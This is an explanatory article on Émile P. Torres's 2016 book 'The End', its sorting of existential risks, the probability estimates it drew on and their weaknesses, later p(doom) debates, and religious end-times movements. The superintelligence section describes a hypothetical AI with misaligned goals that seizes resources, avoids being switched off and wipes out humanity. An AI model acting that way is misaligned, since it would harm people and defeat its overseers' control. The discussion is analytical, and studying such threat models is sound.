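# Émile P. Torres's "The End" (2016): its apocalypse risk estimates, its reception and the author's later views

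## The book, its author in 2016 and the dangers it describes

*The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us about the Apocalypse* is a popular book about how humanity might end. The American philosopher Émile P. Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, wrote it under the name Phil Torres, and the atheist press Pitchstone published it on 16 February 2016. Most of its 288 pages cover scientific disaster scenarios such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and hostile artificial intelligence, while two chapters cover Christian and Islamic beliefs about the end times. Torres thinks the two subjects belong together because people who long for a religious apocalypse may soon have the means to cause a real one. Torres has since broken with much of the thinking behind the book.

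The book popularises existential risk studies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Agential Risks*, an academic paper from the August after the book came out, Torres (2016) dates the field to 1996, when the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in 2002, and the astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wide public with a book in 2003. Research centres followed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Rees co-founded.

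Under the second half of the definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if survivors could never recover from Stone Age conditions. Few people would dispute that, but many of the field's founders were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human body and mind until our descendants are no longer quite human. As Torres explained in the same paper, they see permanent stagnation as a catastrophe partly because it would prevent humanity from reaching that posthuman state. In 2016 Torres reported this without objection.

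Torres came to the subject through religion. They grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family with a roughly dispensationalist outlook, which meant expecting the Rapture, a time of tribulation and the return of Christ. They told INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, that they vividly remembered being afraid that Bill Clinton, who was elected president when Torres was in elementary school, was the Antichrist. In an interview with Religion Dispatches, *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes*, they said that taking such things seriously had hurt them a little psychologically. They later left the faith, became an atheist and started to read about apocalyptic movements.

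According to the author's note on the Goodreads page for *The End*, Torres took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of Maryland and a master's in neuroscience at Brandeis, and spent a year as a special student in Harvard's philosophy department. They did not receive a doctorate until 2023. In 2016 Torres was an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to transhumanism, and ran the X-Risks Institute, which they had founded the previous autumn. They told Religion Dispatches that they had at first found transhumanism unappealing and had noticed hints of religion in it, and that they still thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a coming technological leap came close to some Christian ideas.

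The philosopher Russell Blackford, an IEET fellow, wrote the foreword. The institute's announcement, *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016), described the book as the first non-academic work by a scholar to cover all the most pressing existential risks. That slightly overstates its novelty, since Rees had written for the same public thirteen years earlier, though religion was not half of his argument, as it is of Torres's.

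The book has fourteen chapters, and a Goodreads reader has listed their headings. The first chapter covers definitions, and the next five cover nuclear weapons, pathogens, nanotechnology ("Manufacturing Molecules"), superintelligence ("Our Children Might Kill Us") and the idea that we live in a simulation ("Our Parents Might Kill Us"). Later chapters discuss species loss, climate change, supervolcanoes and comets, risks that nobody has thought of, and the distant future of the sun and the universe. Chapters 12 and 13 are about religious prophecy and its political effects, and the last chapter is about probabilities and survival strategies. Four appendices cover other ways of classifying risks, the story of Zoroastrianism, religion without God, and how to think clearly about what to believe.

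### Natural, technological and environmental dangers

Torres sorted the dangers into three groups in *Agential Risks* and again in *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, a 2016 Vice article co-written with the philosopher Peter Boghossian. The first group consists of asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and exploding stars. These dangers have always existed, and technology can reduce some of them, for instance by pushing an asteroid off course.

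The second group of dangers comes from technology, beginning with the atomic bomb in 1945. Torres told INDY Week that the main existential danger of nuclear war is less the blasts than the soot from burning cities, which could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence come next. Nanotechnology was the most speculative of these. Torres described desktop factories that would assemble objects, including weapons, atom by atom, and a "grey goo" scenario in which tiny self-copying machines turn everything they touch into more of themselves.

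Climate change and the loss of species form the third group. Torres and Boghossian thought neither was likely to kill everyone. They called them "conflict multipliers" because drought, migration and failing states make wars and terrorist attacks more likely, and with them the use of the technologies in the second group. As evidence, Torres told Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova, in the podcast *Existential Risks to Humanity*, about a study that linked climate change to the rise of the Islamic State in Syria. Other researchers have since contested that link. The general mechanism doesn't depend on Syria, but without some such case to support it, it is no more than plausible.

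The groups overlap because pandemics, for example, can come from nature or a laboratory. A geology teacher who reviewed the book in Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* sorted its contents a little differently, classing pandemics, runaway climate change and ecological collapse as both natural and artificial.

Torres's main worry about the technological group was that so much of it is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Biotechnology is the clearest case because it is becoming both more powerful and more accessible. Torres told INDY Week that nature limits how deadly a germ can be, since one that kills its host too quickly does not spread to the next. A person who designs a pathogen does not face that limit. Access is also harder to control than it is for nuclear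 weapons. Bomb-grade uranium is rare and hard to handle, and a government can guard it, whereas anyone with a few microbes can grow more, and laboratory equipment keeps getting cheaper.

Either trend would be less frightening without the other. The rest of the world can watch, bargain with and deter a handful of governments that hold a terrible weapon, and a weak weapon does only local harm even if millions of people have it. But when a weapon is both powerful and widely available, a single person can cause a catastrophe. A simple calculation, which is not Torres's own, illustrates how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who have the means. If each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand with a thousand such people and about 63 percent with a million.

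The argument is weakest on how many people will have the means. Torres and Boghossian granted that biologists were a long way from programming DNA as one programs software, yet they wrote in the same passage that future terrorists would "almost certainly" be able to engineer global pandemics if the trends held. Skill and patience may stay scarce long after laboratory equipment becomes cheap.

The other unknown is how many of those people would want to do it, a question Torres thought the field had neglected. In *Agential Risks*, they asked readers to compare a world that has many doomsday technologies but peaceful inhabitants with one that has a single such technology and a warlike species. The second world is more dangerous, but someone who looked only at the weapons would choose the first. Torres called the part of a risk that comes from who might use a technology, by error or by intent,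 "agential risk". This is why the book discusses religion as well as asteroids and nanobots.

Torres told Religion Dispatches that moratoria on the technologies were "totally unfeasible", especially in the long run, and that policing biotechnology would probably take even more intrusive surveillance than policing uranium.

### The argument about superintelligence

Torres regarded superintelligence, an artificial mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, as the greatest long-term threat to human survival. Torres explained why in the March 2016 INDY Week interview and at more length in *Agential Risks*.

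The argument starts from the fact that signals travel much faster in electronic circuits than in nerves. If engineers copied the structure of a human brain into a computer, Torres told INDY Week, the copy could run many orders of magnitude faster than the original, and the outside world would seem to it to stand still. Torres called this a quantitative superintelligence, meaning one that thinks the way we do but faster. In the paper, Torres used a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a brain sped up a million times would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds and a thousand years in about eight and a half hours.

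Torres also told the newspaper that "virtually everybody agrees" such a copy would be conscious, which was an overstatement. Bostrom relies on a similar assumption in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* and concedes that it is "not entirely uncontroversial". The argument doesn't depend on the copy being conscious, since a fast machine is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. It doesn't require a copied brain either, because the comparison between circuits and nerves applies just as well to the AI systems that companies have built since 2016 by training neural networks on data.

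Torres also described a qualitative superintelligence, a machine whose different architecture might give it access to ideas that humans cannot grasp. A dog cannot understand what an electron is because its brain cannot form the concept. Human brains also evolved, and Torres saw no reason to think that they can form every concept there is. Such a machine could act on the world in ways that would look like magic to us, and we could hardly defend ourselves against methods we were unable to understand. This step is more conjectural than the first. Humans have used mathematics and instruments to work out a good deal of physics that nothing in their evolution prepared them for, and nobody knows the limit of what they can understand this way.

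The third step in the argument is that it is very hard to give a machine goals that match ours. If its goals did match, its speed and strange concepts would not matter much. Torres defined intelligence as the ability to find the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. It follows that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, a claim Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Value misalignment occurs when an AI's goals differ from what humans want or need, and Torres gave examples of how well-meant instructions could lead to it. A machine ordered to eliminate human sadness might eliminate humans. If it measured happiness by smiles, it might fix electrodes to our faces. Torres described the difficulty as the gap between "Do what I say" and "Do what I mean".

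The last step in the argument is that the machine need not be hostile. Torres told INDY Week that it might need energy and cover the Earth with solar panels, or it might have a use for the molecules in our bodies, much as people bulldoze a forest to build a house. *Agential Risks* explains that many different goals could lead to this, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a system that has been switched off can't reach any. The Vice article also uses the solar panel example, but there the machine is trying to solve humanity's energy crisis and kills us by accident. These are different failures, because the machine in Vice badly carries out a goal that people gave it, while the one in the interview may understand people perfectly well and have other goals.

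Torres described a third kind of dangerous superintelligence, besides the hostile and the indifferent, in *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* (2016), an article for the IEET from the week the book was published. This kind has "clumsy fingers" and simply makes a mistake. Humans are the cleverest species on the planet and have still set off a mass extinction, so cleverness evidently does not rule out blunders, and a single blunder by a superintelligence might be enough to wipe out humanity.

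The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligent machine could have terrible goals. To conclude that disaster is likely, one must also believe that its makers will fail to give it good ones. In support, Torres gave examples of how the attempt might go wrong and called the task "incredibly hard". Torres left the timing open and said that their case held whenever the machine arrived. They cited a poll in which most AI researchers expected human-level AI within the century, but remarked that such predictions had a poor record.

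Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had endorsed the book, but in 2017 he argued that AI was no existential threat. He wrote that computers have no emotions, so they will not turn evil or even want anything, and that progress comes in small steps, so there will be time to see trouble coming. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything, and that builders who flatten an ant colony do not hate ants. On timing, Torres answered that cars cannot design better cars, whereas an AI might design a better AI, and so on. The first answer seems decisive. The second is weaker because it shows only that progress could speed up suddenly, and Torres admitted that no one really knew how probable this was.

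### Simulations and "monsters"

The chapter on simulation considers the possibility that we are artificial minds ourselves. The Mountain Beltway reviewer found it the most persuasive account of the idea he had read. In his summary, if people ever build artificial general intelligence, they will have reasons to run simulated worlds full of artificial minds, for research or for fun, and the simulated people might run simulations of their own. Most conscious minds would then be simulated, so ours probably are too. If they are, whoever runs the simulation could kill us by switching it off.

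Bostrom originally concluded only that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, the survivors hardly ever choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. The reviewer's version leaves out the first two. For a book about extinction, the first is at least as interesting as the third, because if it is true, we are not in a simulation and will very likely die out.

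In chapter 10, "monsters" are dangers that are not on anybody's list. Some are undiscovered, as the risk of nuclear winter was before the twentieth century. Others may be permanently beyond human understanding. Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that an asteroid threatens a dog as much as it threatens its owner, but nobody can explain the asteroid to the dog, and there may be dangers that humans are equally unable to understand. Torres took this as a reason to think that people underestimate the total risk. But nobody can assess or prepare for a danger that nobody can conceive of, so the idea is a much better reason for humility than for any particular degree of alarm.

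Torres saw one possible way round the problem, again involving superintelligence. A friendly machine with concepts that we lack might notice such dangers and protect us from them, even if we could not understand its warnings. *Top Three Strategies* names this as one of three large hopes explored in the book. Another was to settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone, and Torres thought this perhaps the most practicable. The third was transhumanism, because Torres believed that people as they are cannot be trusted with what they are about to invent. Torres wrote that "to survive, we must go extinct," hoping that wiser posthumans would replace us.

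## The probability estimates and what they can show

Torres thought in 2016 that the odds against humanity were much worse than most people realised. In the Vice article, Torres and Boghossian cited three estimates in support: a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, from a British government review of climate economics; a 19 percent chance of extinction this century, from a 2008 poll of experts; and Martin Rees's view that civilisation has a 50:50 chance of surviving the century. The last chapter of *The End* also discusses probabilities, but it is unconfirmed whether the same figures appear there.

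### Where the figures come from

The 0.1 percent comes from the Stern Review of 2006, which weighed the cost of climate policy today against benefits that might arrive in a century. Economists usually discount benefits, meaning they count them for less the later they come. Nicholas Stern thought it wrong to care less about people's welfare just because they live later. He discounted their welfare only because there might be nobody left to benefit, and he used 0.1 percent a year as the chance of that.

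If the chance of surviving each year is 0.999, the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk over a century is about 9.5 percent. Bostrom (2012) made the same conversion in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

The 19 percent figure comes from an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, which participants filled in at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. The medians for individual causes were 5 percent each for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4 percent for all wars together, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic, 1 percent for nuclear war and 0.05 percent for a natural pandemic.

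Participants also guessed how likely each danger was to kill at least a million people, or at least a billion. For a natural pandemic, the medians dropped from 60 percent for a million deaths to 5 percent for a billion and 0.05 percent for human extinction. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10, 5 and 5 percent. The participants seem to have thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone else too.

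In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put the chance that our present civilisation survives to 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". Aird's database of existential risk estimates (2020) lists two more that were in print when Torres wrote. John Leslie thought in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". If the risk is the same in each century, this is at least 6.9 percent per century, since the fifth root of 0.7 is about 0.931. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was probably 25 percent or more, but he didn't say over what period.

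| Estimate | Event | Period | Risk as given | Risk per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% or more | 6.9% or more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | 25% or more | No conversion possible |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more | 51% or more |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Human extinction | One year | 0.1% | 9.5% |
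| Oxford poll, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) | 20.5% |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same every year. Torres believed that it was rising as dangerous technologies spread. If so, an average over five centuries is a poor guide to the risk in any one century.

### Extinction and car crashes

Torres and Boghossian opened their article by claiming that human extinction is at least 9.5 times likelier to kill you than a car crash. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, gave an American's yearly chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395, or about 0.0106 percent. Stern's 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction is 9.4 times as large. Over a lifetime of 78 years, a person's risk would be about 1 in 120 for a crash and 7.5 percent for extinction, which is nine times as large. The claim is roughly right if Stern's estimate is, but "at least" is wrong because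 both ratios are below 9.5.

A group of Oxford researchers had to qualify a very similar claim that year. In a report on global catastrophic risks, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute had written that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016) traced how Stern's number was used. The researchers wrote in the report's text that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which was technically accurate, but in a full-page pull quote they called the figure an "estimate", which was false. Robinson Meyer then built an article in The Atlantic around the car crash comparison.

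A critic on Tumblr, whom *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) describes as a mathematician, pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number for a model. The Oxford researchers conceded this in an errata post that linked to the critique. The Atlantic also corrected its article, but Sandman noted that the correction misstated a one-in-a-thousand chance as ".01".

Torres and Boghossian were more careful at first. They called Stern's 0.1 percent figure an assumption, wrote that the review "stipulates" it, and warned that estimates of this sort could be wrong. But in the next paragraph they treated it as an estimate, though nobody had estimated it, comparing it with "estimates offered by others" and finding it "quite low". By the end of the article, they were writing that "the best current estimates" suggested an existential catastrophe was more likely to kill you than a car accident.

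A weaker version of the comparison holds without Stern. Extinction is as likely as a fatal crash if its yearly risk is 1 in 9,395, or about 1.1 percent a century. Every figure that can go in the last column of the table is well above that, but some later figures are not. In July 2019 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 1 percent chance that no humans would be alive in 2100, and the philosopher William MacAskill also put existential risk this century at 1 percent. On those numbers, extinction is about as likely to kill you as a car crash, rather than 9.5 times as likely, though equal odds would still surprise most people.

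### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Several figures between 7 and 51 percent are about different things, and one of them isn't a measurement, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the truth is somewhere in the middle.

Aird left Stern's number out of his database because Stern had not meant it as an estimate. Taken literally, the number also has odd consequences, since a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would give humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another ten thousand years. The rate cannot have applied throughout the past either, because a species facing that risk would almost certainly not have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, as ours has. One could defend 0.1 percent as a guess about the present technological age, but Stern's reason for choosing it had nothing to do with engineered pathogens or superintelligence.

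Rees's 50 percent estimate was about civilisation. Cities, governments and modern agriculture could all collapse while millions of people survived, and if their descendants rebuilt, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe. Someone could consistently accept Rees's estimate and put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Bostrom's 25 percent is also broader than an estimate of extinction, because it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

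The poll did ask about extinction, but Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more probable after seeing it broken down into parts, and the questionnaire listed eight separate ways for people to die. Bostrom added in his later paper that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider expert community. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried about them than most people are.

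The estimates aren't independent either. Aird warned that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's numbers or talked to each other at length. Bostrom, for instance, co-wrote the report on the poll six years after publishing his own figure. Agreement among their estimates is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

Despite these warnings, Aird's spreadsheet includes an average of the estimates of total risk, 18.2 percent per century. It combines eight figures, some for extinction, some for existential catastrophe and one, from Rees, for the end of civilisation. The average is not much use, because leaving out Rees's figure, which answers a different question, would lower it to 13.5 percent.

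### How people arrive at such numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They found that 45 percent of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

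Researchers can estimate the probability of some dangers from past events. Craters and volcanic deposits, for example, give a rough idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth and supervolcanoes erupt. If a danger has no such record, researchers can break the event into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. A laboratory might cause a flu pandemic, for instance, if a worker caught an engineered virus and the laboratory then failed to contain it. This simple model evidently doesn't help much when people disagree about its inputs, since two sets of authors used it for the same risk and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

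Others have tried to estimate the risk without evidence about particular dangers. The best-known attempt is the doomsday argument, which Leslie helped to develop. If you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the first 5 percent, so the number of people still to come is probably not enormously larger than the number born so far. Philosophers dispute nearly every step. In Beard and colleagues' review, one version gives a 20 percent chance of extinction within the next century and another gives less than 2.5 percent for the next 5,100 years. They rated such arguments very low for rigour but allowed that they might provide a starting point. They also thought that Bostrom had reached his 2002 figure by adjusting a starting point of this kind for "the balance of evidence".

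Beard and colleagues put Stern and Rees among individuals who gave an opinion without clear reasoning. They did not object to expert judgement itself. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but hardly anyone who had published an estimate reported having had any. Experts mostly gave a precise number and surrounded it with vague language. Beard and colleagues suspected that they did this partly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes an expert look less credible and setting out the reasoning makes it easier to attack.

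Polls can be more accurate than individuals when people's errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. Conference participants have been listening to the same talks and to each other, so it is doubtful that their errors are independent, and averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Beard and colleagues preferred structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk.

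### What rough numbers are good for

Beard and colleagues nevertheless thought the field needs numerical estimates. Money and attention are limited, and anyone deciding whether to spend them on pandemics or asteroids is at least implicitly comparing probabilities. Dual-use technologies make such comparisons harder to avoid. Superintelligence, for instance, was both Torres's greatest long-term fear and one of their main hopes, and whether building it would be wise depends on how likely each outcome is.

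Bostrom argued that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it is empty. He also argued that when an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, because the chance that it contains a serious mistake is surely much higher than one in a billion.

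He also argued that the exact probability matters less than one might think, because the stakes are so large. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about 10^16 human lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. For anyone who accepts this, it makes little difference whether the risk this century is 2 percent or 20. But the argument only works if the loss of people who would otherwise have been born counts in the same way as the deaths of existing people, and many people reject that.

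A more modest defence of the estimates does not need the 10^16 lives. In the 2008 poll, the median estimate for an engineered pandemic was forty times that for a natural one. A gap that large could remain even if the polling was quite sloppy, and it has independent support because humans have a long record of surviving natural diseases but none of surviving designed ones. The gap between 5 percent for AI and 4 percent for war has no such support. The estimates are therefore of some use for choosing between dangers that differ enormously in probability, but of very little use for finer distinctions.

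### p(doom)

Since 2016, most of the argument over numbers has been about AI. The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology, which had tied with AI in the 2008 poll.

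Ord meant his figures only to show the right order of magnitude, but even this was ambitious for AI. The 2020 estimates in Aird's database range from 0.05 percent to 50 percent, a factor of a thousand, though the lowest covers only one route to catastrophe. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had estimated that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. "I made up 10%," he said, adding that he would give different numbers if asked again.

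In February 2026, 59 people at a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 19 percent from 2008, because the earlier question was about extinction alone. One person at the summit put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. As in 2008, most respondents had already decided that the risk deserved their attention.

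A wider group gave much lower estimates in a 2022 forecasting exercise, which Shendruk (2026) describes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. In the exercise, 169 experts in AI and forecasting estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk had the highest group median, 4.75 percent, but individual answers within nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 percent.

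Such a number is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term was insiders' shorthand until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly over the decade, that is a little over 1 percent a year, ten times Stern's figure and about a hundred times the risk of dying in a car crash.

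Other well-known figures had been giving similar numbers for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports an estimate of 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10 to 20 percent, but that August he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, agrees that any guess is wild but considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

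Axios pointed out that a 10 percent estimate can mean different things to researchers and to the public. Researchers may use it as shorthand for being very unsure about something unprecedented. The public hears it as they would hear an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. That reaction seems reasonable in one respect, both to people who trust the methods behind such estimates and to people who doubt them, because a builder who cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has not shown that the product is safe.

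Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks people should ignore it. Estimates of plane crash risk are based on over a century of safety records, but there are no such records for AI extinction. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's. She also notes that the organisers of a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers warned of signs that the respondents were not accurate forecasters.

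With so little data, the difference between one person's estimate of 10 percent and another's of 25 percent should carry little weight. But the lack of data does not suggest that the risk is low. It undermines a confident estimate of 0.1 percent as much as one of 50 percent, and experts who forecast badly can err in either direction.

Shendruk adds that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Beard and colleagues discuss this problem as the "anthropic shadow". People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was.

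## The contrast with religious end-times belief, and how readers received it

The book treats religious prophecies of Armageddon and warnings that machines or a plague may soon destroy humanity as branches of eschatology, the study of how the world or humanity ends. Torres acknowledged that the two sound alike. They told Religion Dispatches that people have expected the end throughout history, from the first Christians to Marxists, and wondered whether existential risk studies was just the latest example. In 2016, Torres argued that the new warnings were different in kind because they rested on evidence rather than revelation.

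The interviewer objected that we can observe evolution but not hostile aliens. Torres replied that we don't see quarks either, and that what matters is whether there are good reasons to believe something. The principle is sound, but quarks are a poor example, because physicists have tested the theory in experiments it could have failed. Nobody had tested the claims about grey goo or superintelligence in that way, and the case for worrying about them was an argument about what is possible. The contrast with religion is therefore clear for asteroids but much weaker for the dangers that worried Torres most. Still, anyone can check an argument for errors, while a revelation is evidence only to people who already accept its source.

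Torres discussed prophecies they thought false because, as a Goodreads reviewer quotes the book, "beliefs about the future affect actions in the present." In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2016), an article for *Skeptic* magazine, Torres conceded that most believers pose no immediate danger, except that they may ignore problems such as global warming that have no place in scripture. A small minority tries to help the prophecy along, which the historian Richard Landes calls "active cataclysmic". Such people have existed for centuries without being able to do very much. In Debunking Christianity's *The Islamic State is a Preview of Apocalyptic Terrorism this Century* (2016), Torres feared that future killers would be able to kill more people, which they compared to digging mass graves with a bulldozer instead of a shovel.

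Richard Fenn had already warned that modern civilisations can no longer risk apocalyptic belief, and he blamed mainstream churches for keeping it respectable. Torres's contribution was to connect this warning to the literature on existential risk.

### Israel and Dabiq

Dispensationalists divide history into seven periods, the last of which is the Millennium. In the usual version, Christ takes believers up to heaven in the Rapture, then returns seven years later to begin a thousand-year reign. As ChristianWeek's *Rescuing salvation from the dispensational apocalypse* explains, the scheme includes a future for the nation of Israel, so many adherents read news from Israel as a sign of the end. Torres was concerned about how this affects American policy. *Apocalypse Soon?* mentions an "Armageddon lobby" and reports that Ronald Reagan used biblical prophecy to make sense of world events.

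Writers disagree about how much such beliefs affect policy. Among those listed in Christianity Today's *Dispensationalism*, Bonnie Kristian thinks the doctrine is declining as theology but more influential than ever in politics, while John Wilsey denies that fascination with the end times explains why evangelicals support Israel. WORLD's *Visions of the apocalypse* recounts that in June 2025, the morning after American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, the preacher Jonathan Cahn told his church in New Jersey that Ezekiel had named Iran among the nations that would attack Israel. But Cahn was interpreting a strike that had already happened, and since people can fit the prophecy to almost any event, it is weak evidence about what caused this one.

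Torres also put the Armageddon lobby in the same "active cataclysmic" class as the Islamic State. That class seems too broad, because voters who want their government to back Israel are not planning a massacre. If they endanger humanity, they do so by influencing what a nuclear-armed state does in a crisis.

The Islamic State is a clearer case than al-Qaeda, whose references to prophecy had been mostly symbolic, according to *The Coming Final Battle* (2015). The Islamic State captured Dabiq, a town in northern Syria where some traditions place the final battle. It fought hard for the town in 2014, even though Dabiq has just over 3,000 inhabitants and almost no military value. Torres explained the prophecy in HuffPost's *What Does the Islamic State Actually Believe*. A Muslim army meets the "Romans", whom the group took to be the Western coalition. A third of the Muslims flee, a third die,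 and the rest win and then conquer Constantinople. The Antichrist then appears, and Jesus returns to kill him.

According to another tradition, there will be twelve rightful caliphs. The Islamic State counted its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, as the eighth, and Torres warned that killing him might increase apocalyptic fervour by bringing the end closer. Al-Baghdadi died in 2019, when he set off a suicide vest as American forces closed in. The group has since named at least four successors, which brings the count to twelve or more.

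### Who would press the button

In the August 2016 paper on agential risk, the danger posed by a technology's users, Torres asked who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. Torres thought this excluded most governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and need it to continue to exist. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

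Torres listed five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- a superintelligence, which Torres counted as an agent in its own right and not merely a tool;
- individuals with private grievances, such as the two Columbine school shooters;
- radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without us, or without our civilisation;
- religious terrorists, above all apocalyptic ones;
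- rogue states, which are unlikely to want extinction but might impose a permanent global tyranny.

The second group is arguably the largest, according to the paper. Torres also thought many more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose. Government laboratories had already mishandled dangerous germs, and hobbyists would have far less supervision.

Religious terrorists come close to meeting both conditions, but the paper concedes that no notable group has met them together. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 12 people by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Torres saw this as an attempt to set off the apocalypse, though according to other accounts the cult was trying to disrupt a coming police raid. The cult expected its members to survive Armageddon. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 believed that a spacecraft would collect them,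 and they attacked nobody. Torres thought that a group combining the two tendencies might yet appear.

This concession weakens the argument more than Torres allowed. Someone who sincerely believes the Dabiq prophecy would not want to release a germ that kills everyone, because the prophecy requires a victorious Muslim army to survive and march on Constantinople. Dispensationalists expect Christ himself to bring about the end. People with such beliefs might still start a very large war, and Torres was right that a war can do more damage than anyone intended, but that danger comes from miscalculation, and secular governments share it.

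Torres expected apocalyptic movements to multiply as environmental disasters and new technologies upset people's lives, and named dates to watch. One was the Islamic year 1500, which falls in about 2076. As the year 1400 began in 1979, militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, claiming that the Mahdi, Islam's end-times saviour, was among them. The timing makes this a good example for Torres to cite. Torres's other example, the Iranian Revolution, is less convincing because it had succeeded nine months earlier and had many political causes.

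### Whether belief leads to violence

Belief in an approaching end is too common to predict violence by itself. Torres cited polls in which 41 percent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and 72 percent of Iraqis expected the Mahdi in their lifetime. In a more recent survey led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans thought the world would end while they were alive, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. A third of American adults is more than 80 million people, and hardly any of them have hurt anyone because of this belief. Hopes of a remade world have also inspired peaceful movements, and TORCH's *The Apocalyptic Imagination* gives Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples.

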